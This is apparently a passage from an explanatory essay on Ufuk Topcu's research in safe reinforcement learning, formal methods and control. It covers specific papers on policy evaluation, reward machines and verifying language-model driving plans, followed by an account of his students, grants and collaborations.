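Steps within a run depend on each other, which can bias an estimate made from a single run. For example, a robot stuck in a doorway might get free with probability 0.5 at each attempt. A run in which it gets free on the first attempt gives an estimate of 1, one that takes two attempts gives 1/2, and so on. Over many runs, these estimates average about 0.69, although the true probability is 0.5. Karabag and Topcu show that the error can be as large as 0.22 in an example of this kind. Many earlier analyses avoided the issue by assuming independent samples.

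Their theorem bounds the number of recorded runs N needed for the estimated value of a policy to be within ε of its true value, with high probability. In its simplest form, without logarithmic factors and a second term which ensures that each action appears in the records at all, the bound is

N ≳ S / ((1 − γ)⁴ · x · ε²).

S is the number of states, 1/(1 − γ) is the expected length of a run, and x is how often per run the recorded policy takes its least frequent action. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many runs. Dependence between steps does not change the order of growth.

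The proof assumes that:

- the runs are independent of each other, even though the steps within them are not;
- a known, fixed policy produced them all;
- every run has the same chance of ending at each step.

The main alternative, importance sampling, reweights each recorded run by how much more likely it would be under the new policy. Its bound grows exponentially with the length of the run. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each recorded action, a ten-step run gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a twenty-step run gets over a million. A few runs can then dominate the estimate.

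Coverage is the important condition for safety. Records of the actions a given policy often takes are enough to evaluate it. To find the best policy with the simple method, however, the theorem requires records of every action in every state, so somebody must have tried even the dangerous ones. Karabag and Topcu note that a pessimistic model, which assumes the worst where data are thin, can relax this requirement. A user can't calculate the bound directly because it depends on the unknown environment, but the paper describes ways to estimate the accuracy from the data.

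They also propose an estimator for nearly predictable systems that adds √N extra counts to the most common outcome, where N is the number of samples. This can reduce the average error when data are scarce. But if a robot slipped in 5 of 100 attempts, it lowers the estimated risk of slipping from 5% to about 4.5%, whereas a safety case should err towards overestimating risk.

### Learning what the task is

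As a postdoc at Austin, Zhe Xu worked on agents that are not given a specification. He had already published with Agung Julius on inferring temporal logic formulas from data.

*Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Topcu, 2019) uses temporal logic formulas to carry knowledge from one task to another. In its first example, a robot in a 9 × 9 grid had to reach a green region, stay there for at least 4 time units, and then reach a yellow region before time 40. In the new task, the regions were elsewhere and the required stay was 5 units. The robot was given none of this information and only received a reward of 100 or −10 at the end.

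The robot first practised each task for 10,000 episodes with ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action in each state. It succeeded 46 times in the old task and 19 times in the new one. For each task, the method used these successes and a sample of 200 failures to infer a formula that distinguished success from failure. The formula for the new task was roughly "reach this region between times 5 and 18 and stay for 5 units, then reach that region between times 24 and 39". Among formulas that fit, the method favours those that a random path would rarely satisfy, because they are more informative about what success requires.

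Both formulas had the same structure, so the method matched up their parts. It then turned the new formula into an automaton with clocks, which the robot uses to track its progress and the time elapsed. Finally, it copied over what the robot had learned at the corresponding stage of the old task.

| Method on the new task | Average episodes to reach the best policy |
|---|---|
| Q-learning on recent states | 834,590 |
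| Q-learning with the inferred formula | 13,850 |
| The same, starting from the old task's values | 2,220 |

The last figure evidently leaves out the 10,000 practice episodes, and the robot also had to learn the old task. The gain from the formula is therefore much more convincing than the further gain from transfer. In a second example, transfer gave the robot a head start, but the robot needed about 6,000 episodes to reach the best policy with or without it. The gain also depends on the choice of formula, since with a vaguer one in the first example, the robot had not found the best policy after 2 million episodes.

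Xu's other line uses reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks progress through a task and determines the reward at each stage. Take the task "fetch coffee, then deliver it to the office":

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | robot reaches the coffee machine | Carrying coffee | 0 |
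| No coffee yet | robot reaches the office | No coffee yet | 0 |
| Carrying coffee | robot reaches the office | Done | 1 |

Any other event leaves the stage unchanged and earns no reward. Entering the office sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0, so the reward depends on the stage as well as the robot's position. Treating the two together as the state makes the problem an ordinary MDP again. The robot keeps separate value estimates for each stage and can update all of them after every step.

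Toro Icarte's method requires the user to supply the reward machine in advance. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) presents a method in which the agent learns the machine along with the policy. The agent acts on its current guess of the machine, saves any run whose rewards contradict that guess, and infers the smallest machine that fits all the saved runs.

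In the coffee task, the agent might start with a reward machine that never gives a reward. It then happens to pass the coffee machine and the office, in that order, and gets a reward of 1, which contradicts its reward machine. The smallest reward machine that fits has a single stage and gives a reward for any visit to the office. The agent goes straight to the office and gets nothing, which is the second contradiction. Now it needs two stages, with and without coffee. If it later delivers a second coffee and gets nothing, it adds the stage "done".

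Xu and colleagues tested the method on four office tasks, including this one, in a 9 × 12 grid. The method found the best policies within 150,000 steps, while two other learning methods had reached only 60% of the best average reward after 200,000. In a driving task with right-of-way rules, it needed fewer than 100,000 steps, while the others still received almost no reward after two million.

They prove that the agent eventually finds the best policy, but the proof requires very long episodes. For a grid with 108 states and a three-stage machine, the formula gives about 10³³ steps per episode, but the office experiments used 1,000. Finding the smallest machine is also computationally hard, so they tested a version with a shortcut that the proof doesn't cover, and it still worked.

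In terms of safety, this approach is close to the opposite of shielding, because the simulated car learned the traffic rules by breaking them and losing its reward. That is fine in a simulator, and a rule learned there could perhaps serve as the specification for a shield later.

Xu has continued this work at Arizona State University, where his group has a project on temporal causal reinforcement learning. In 2023 he, Daniel Neider, Topcu and others added knowledge of cause and effect over time to the task automaton. If the automaton includes the fact that coffee is unavailable after a fuse blows, for example, the agent can end the attempt at that point instead of continuing until time runs out.

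### Checking plans from language models

A plan that a language model writes for a robot may break rules that the model never learned or doesn't apply. Topcu's current student Yunhao Yang and former student Cyrus Neary worked with him on converting such plans into a form that a computer can verify. In 2022 they and Jean-Raphaël Gaglione developed GLM2FSA, an algorithm that converts a list of written steps into an automaton.

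Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, used GLM2FSA to train a model without human raters. Carr was an author of this paper, but Neary was not. The team asked the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, for the steps of driving tasks such as turning right at a traffic light. In a second query, they had Llama 2 rephrase the steps in a fixed vocabulary, and GLM2FSA turned them into a controller. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a system, then tested the controller against 15 traffic rules in a model of the intersection.

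In each pair of plans for the same task, the preferred plan was the one that satisfied more rules. Training on about 3,000 such pairs raised the share of rules satisfied from 60% to 90%. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer.

The checker found a flaw in one of the original plans. The car checked the light, looked for traffic from the left, waited for pedestrians on the right, and then turned. While it waited for the pedestrians, the light could turn red and another car could arrive from the left, but the car didn't check again before turning. After fine-tuning, the model wrote a plan that satisfied every rule, in which the car checked for cars and pedestrians together just before turning.

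People still have to write the rules and the model of the intersection, so the method automates only the rating. The verification also assumes that the car perceives everything correctly and that its actions succeed. Yang and colleagues argue that the guarantees carry over to real roads because an object detector was about as accurate on real photographs as on simulated ones. That doesn't follow, since a detector that misses pedestrians equally often in both settings would pass the same test.

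A model that satisfies 90% of the rules still breaks some, so for driving it would make sense to keep the checker running after training and reject any plan that fails.

In 2025 Neel Bhatt, Yang, Topcu and others extended the approach to models that plan from camera images. Their method separately estimates how likely the model is to have misread the scene and how likely its plan is to break a specification. If the model is likely to have misread the scene, the robot can look again before it acts.

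## Careers, joint projects and meetings across the three fields

Topcu gave a keynote at the 2022 conference on Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control (HSCC), which covers systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. In the talk's abstract, *Autonomous systems in the intersection of formal methods, learning, and controls*, he argues that the boundaries between disciplines "delay and possibly even obstruct progress" on autonomous systems, and that the problems need solutions that combine learning, formal methods and control.

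Topcu gave two examples. One was physics-informed neural networks, which learn how a system moves but have known physics built in. If an engineer knows that a drone obeys Newton's laws but not how much drag it experiences, the network only has to learn the drag. The other was joint task inference and reinforcement learning, in which an agent works out what its task is while learning to do it, as in the reward-machine work with Xu. Topcu wrote that these methods improve data efficiency "by several orders of magnitude". The gain was smaller in the grid-world experiment with Xu, where an inferred formula cut training by a factor of about 60.

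A more recent example comes from a 2026 control workshop. Topcu and Thorpe, in *From adaptation to estimation*, describe a controller for a machine whose behavior changes while it runs, as a drone's does when it picks up a load. Neural networks first learn a set of basic motion patterns g₁, …, gₖ, and the model of the machine is a weighted sum of them:

f = c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … + cₖgₖ

When conditions change, the controller keeps the patterns and re-estimates only the weights c, using a Kalman filter, a standard control tool that updates an estimate after each measurement and tracks its uncertainty. A receding-horizon planner then chooses actions that satisfy the safety constraints for every set of weights consistent with the measurements so far. The controller adapts quickly because it never has to retrain a network, but the constraints protect the machine only if some weighted sum of the learned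 patterns describes its new behavior well. The method combines learning and control, but nothing in the abstract involves temporal logic or synthesis, so hybrid work in Topcu's sense doesn't always use all three fields.

### Former students

Franck Djeumou is the clearest case of a student who carried a theme from Topcu's group into his own. He finished his PhD in 2023 and planned to spend a year at the Toyota Research Institute, according to the Center for Autonomy (2023). He has been an assistant professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute since fall 2024. His group studies "structured and safe learning on the fly with scarce information", for example how to keep an aircraft flying after a part fails.

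Topcu had been leading a large Air Force project on almost exactly this subject since 2018. While Djeumou was a student, Djeumou, Zutshi and Topcu (2021) presented a case study on an F-16 in *On-The-Fly, Data-driven Reachability Analysis and Control of Unknown Systems*. They used reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system could get into, and treated the system's dynamics as unknown. The Air Force and DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the work.

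Cyrus Neary has moved further from formal methods. As a student, he wanted to use prior knowledge to help verify RL systems, according to UT Austin. After a postdoc at Mila, an AI institute in Québec, he became an assistant professor at the University of British Columbia. His profile there describes work on AI systems that engineers can assemble from parts. It lists reinforcement learning and control among his interests, but not formal methods or safety.

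Mahsa Ghasemi, who co-wrote the 2023 survey with Topcu, also earned a PhD at UT Austin and is now an assistant professor at Purdue, according to the university's *Mahsa Ghasemi* profile. Ghasemi's AKADEMI group works on safe decision-making under uncertainty, at the intersection of learning and control. The group considers formal methods, robotics and machine learning useful background for applicants.

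The Center for Autonomy's 2023 announcement names four of Topcu's graduates from that spring and summer. It is a fairer sample of his students' careers than a list of professors, which leaves out the students who did something else. The four are Djeumou; Mustafa Karabag, who stayed on as a postdoc; Dhananjay Raju, who went to Apple to work on formal verification of processors; and Parham Gohari, who went to Navy Federal Credit Union. Raju's job directly uses formal methods, though not for learning systems. UT Austin describes Karabag's research as controlling the flow of information in adversarial settings, which is closer to security than to safe RL.

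It is unclear where three students whose papers matter most here now work. Savas expected to finish his PhD in 2022, with a dissertation on "manipulative decision-making", and his résumé lists nothing later. Cubuktepe's personal page predates his graduation. The Oden Institute, UT Austin's computational science institute and home of the Center for Autonomy, lists Steven Carr as a postdoctoral fellow, but his biography there still describes him as a student. None of the three is on UT Austin's current list of group members, though Carr was still publishing on shields with Topcu in 2025.

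### Postdocs and colleagues trained elsewhere

Zhe Xu took his doctorate at Rensselaer under Agung Julius and joined Arizona State in January 2021. According to Arizona State University's *Zhe Xu* profile, his research combines control theory, formal methods and machine learning. He began his work on inferring formulas before he came to Austin. He may have gained the connection to reinforcement learning there, but Julius deserves at least as much credit as Topcu for his training.

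Nils Jansen received his doctorate from RWTH Aachen University in 2015, with a thesis on finding bugs in probabilistic systems. According to Radboud University's *Nils Jansen appointed Professor of Safe and Dependable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he then spent just over a year at Austin and more than six years at Radboud before becoming a full professor at Ruhr University Bochum, where he holds the chair of AI and Formal Methods. He has also held the Radboud professorship since September 2025. Safe reinforcement learning and formal verification are central to his group's work.

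Jansen's list of publications gives a rough picture of how his research changed when he started working with Topcu. The titles he lists from before 2016 are about counterexamples, probabilistic programs and Markov models with unknown parameters, and none mentions reinforcement learning or partial observability. The first title to mention reinforcement learning is the 2016 paper he wrote with Topcu and others. The first about planning under partial observability, in 2017, also has Topcu as a coauthor. Jansen began appearing at control conferences that same year, again with Topcu.

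Ideas also passed from Aachen to Topcu's group. In 2015 Jansen and his Aachen colleagues released PROPhESY, a tool for Markov models in which some probabilities are unknown. Two years later Cubuktepe, Jansen, Topcu and others analysed the same kind of model by solving a sequence of convex optimisation problems. Cubuktepe later used a similar method to find robust controllers for uncertain POMDPs, which is part of his best-known work with Topcu.

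Melkior Ornik, who coauthored the entropy paper with Savas, came to Austin as a postdoc in 2017 with a doctorate from Toronto. He joined the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2019, and his profile there lists him as an associate professor from 2026. He lists safety-critical control and learning methods in control among his interests, but not formal methods.

Jie Fu's lab looks the most like Topcu's, but the link between them is one of the least certain. Fu is an associate professor who works on provably correct autonomous systems and whose lab integrates control theory, machine learning and formal methods, according to the University of Florida's *Jie Fu* profile. Fu earned a doctorate at Delaware in 2013 and was at the University of Pennsylvania from 2013 to 2015, according to the *Jie Fu 0002* entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography. Topcu was in the same department at Penn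 before he moved to Austin, and the two published together in 2018, with Carr and Jansen among their coauthors. This makes Fu a colleague with the same interests, but it doesn't show that Topcu supervised Fu or which of them influenced the other.

### The Center for Autonomy and the shared grants

The Center for Autonomy has eight core research groups, according to the Oden Institute's *Ufuk Topcu on the Future of Trustworthy Autonomy* (2026). Their subjects range from air traffic and spacecraft to game theory and the foundations of machine learning. Topcu told the institute that the Center's composition is "very intentional." NASA, the National Science Foundation, several branches of the US military and Sandia National Laboratories support its work, according to the Oden Institute's *Center for Autonomy* page.

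The center has changed who supervises whom. Six of the seventeen graduate students on UT Austin's list have an adviser besides Topcu, and for four of them it is David Fridovich-Keil, a center member who works on game theory and control. At least five of the seventeen mention games or game theory in their biographies, while only Yunhao Yang mentions formal methods. Biographies are a crude measure, but they suggest that the students' interests have shifted towards interactions between agents.

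Grants have brought in people from further away. The largest ones with published details are:

| Project | Amount | Topcu's role | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning on the fly, Air Force, 2018 | $7.5 million | Leader | Northeastern, Princeton |
| Human-machine interaction, NSF, 2019 | $5.5 million | Co-leader | New Mexico (lead), Colorado, Purdue |
| Autonomous air cargo, NASA | $8 million | Leader | MIT, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Morgan State and others |

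The Air Force money came from the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a Defense Department program for problems that cross disciplines. The goal was a drone that could keep flying after sudden damage, with little data on how it now behaves. The team included the mathematicians Charles Fefferman of Princeton and Rachel Ward and Arie Israel of UT Austin, according to UT Austin's *Ufuk Topcu Leads $7.5 Million Project to Create Truly Autonomous Systems* (2018). Israel said his algorithms could extract a great deal from sparse data but took a long time to run, which is a serious problem when an aircraft is falling.

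AFOSR's *Verifiable, Control-Oriented Learning On The Fly*, the Air Force research office's project description, explains how the project's parts would fit together. The learning part would combine new data with known physics to bound the model's error. The verification part would then use the model to check whether a control strategy still left the aircraft a safe way to continue. A third part would balance learning more about the aircraft against the risk of losing it, since a maneuver that reveals a lot may also be dangerous. The description also says the project would pursue many of these connections between disciplines "for the first time", but a promise in a research plan is weak evidence of novelty.

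Meeko Oishi of the University of New Mexico led the NSF project, which aimed to help novices work with autonomous machines. The project planned to combine verification in advance with monitoring and shielding while the system runs, according to the Oden Institute's *$5.5 million NSF Project with Topcu's Group to Improve Human and Autonomous* (2019). Within two years of the shielding paper, someone outside the original team was leading a funded project that included shielding, although Topcu was also on the project and may have suggested it. Adam Thorpe, who wrote the 2026 workshop abstract with Topcu, did his PhD with Oishi before joining Topcu's group as a postdoc. The joint project is a likely explanation for his move.

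The Center for Autonomy's *UT Austin Highlighted in NASA's ULI 10-Year Impact Feature* (2026) describes the NASA project's algorithms for routing cargo aircraft and keeping them safely apart, which the team tested with a mixture of simulation and flying drones. UT Austin names John-Paul Clarke and Karen Willcox as co-leaders.

Topcu's two newest projects, which have had little time to produce results, are about certification and ethics. One, a MURI with Tufts, Columbia, Stanford, Virginia and Iowa State, develops what he calls dynamic certification. Regulators usually certify a machine once, before it enters service, which makes little sense if the machine keeps learning afterwards. Topcu wants certification to continue for as long as the system runs, and to include what its operators currently know about its behavior, under which conditions and with how much confidence. The other MURI, HAMLET,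 deals with teams of people and machines. The Center for Autonomy says it will develop ways to test and verify autonomous systems that make ethical decisions.

### Meetings and public roles

In June 2022 the Lorentz Center, a Dutch venue for scientific workshops, hosted a meeting on Rigorous Automated Planning. Jansen organised it with Topcu, Jana Tumova, Alessandro Abate and Matthijs Spaan, and the participants came from AI, planning, robotics and formal methods. Abate helped develop logically-constrained reinforcement learning, so the meeting brought together researchers from two competing approaches.

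The meeting probably didn't introduce the organisers to each other. By then Jansen had already published with the other four, including a 2019 paper with Tumova and Topcu and two 2021 papers with Spaan, Carr and Topcu. If this network had a hub, it was Jansen. He wrote afterwards that the participants had identified many "challenges and synergies", but he didn't name a paper or project that came out of the meeting.

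The group's 2023 survey brought together people from different stages of Topcu's career, from Wongpiromsarn at Caltech to Ghasemi and his other students at Austin. It collects the basics of specification and synthesis, otherwise scattered across several literatures, for newcomers from control or machine learning.

Topcu was also on the council of the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that helps computer scientists set out research priorities, at the time of the 2022 keynote. UT Austin now describes his membership in the past tense. The seat gave him a chance to influence which problems others work on, but it isn't evidence that they followed his advice. He and his group also comment regularly in the press. In 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* interviewed Topcu about the risks of giving spacecraft more autonomy, and an Austin television station interviewed Neel Bhatt about whether Texas law was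 keeping up with robotaxis.

### Do the papers reach all three fields?

If Topcu's work really connects the three fields, his papers should appear where each of them publishes. Jansen's publication list, which runs to late 2022, makes a partial check possible. It includes 22 papers with Topcu:

| Field | Papers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 8 | *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* (4), American Control Conference (2), two other conferences |
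| Verification | 7 | TACAS (3), three other conferences, one journal |
| Artificial intelligence | 6 | IJCAI (3), AAAI, an AAAI symposium, one journal |
| Robotics | 1 | Robotics: Science and Systems |

The spread is remarkably even, and few researchers could publish in all of these venues. But it comes from a single collaboration, and Jansen's background in verification probably raises the number in the second row. Savas, by comparison, lists two selected papers with Topcu, both in control venues.

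The table includes no machine learning conferences. Jansen had a paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest, in 2022, but without Topcu. More recent work with language models has started to fill this gap. In 2025, Bhatt, Yang, Topcu and others published at the Conference on Machine Learning and Systems a method for separating perception errors from planning errors. Even so, this sample is much stronger evidence of links between control, verification and general AI than of links to mainstream machine learning.

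To show that this work connected the three fields, someone would have to find researchers from one field who started using methods from another after reading it. Publishing in all three isn't enough, because a control engineer can read the control papers and never open the ones on verification.

Co-authorship shows that people worked together, but not who had the idea, who learned from whom, or what each would have done otherwise. Two researchers may write a paper together because they already thought alike, as Topcu and Fu perhaps did.

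Citations are also limited evidence of influence. Researchers cite a paper because they build on it, but also to criticise it, to fill out a survey of related work or to satisfy a reviewer. When they do build on it, the citation credits every author equally. Someone who cites the 2017 shielding paper, for example, may have learned about shields from the earlier work at Graz. Heck and colleagues state that their framework extends the 2017 shield, which is much stronger evidence than a citation count because it identifies what they used. But it shows the influence of a method that Topcu developed with five co-authors.

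Comparing a researcher's work before and after contact with Topcu is more informative, and Jansen's turn to reinforcement learning in 2016 is consistent with Topcu having influenced him. But Jansen wrote that 2016 paper with Sebastian Junges, its first author, and Joost-Pieter Katoen, both of whom had worked with him at Aachen. The Aachen researchers may already have been moving towards reinforcement learning and found in Topcu a partner interested in the same problem.
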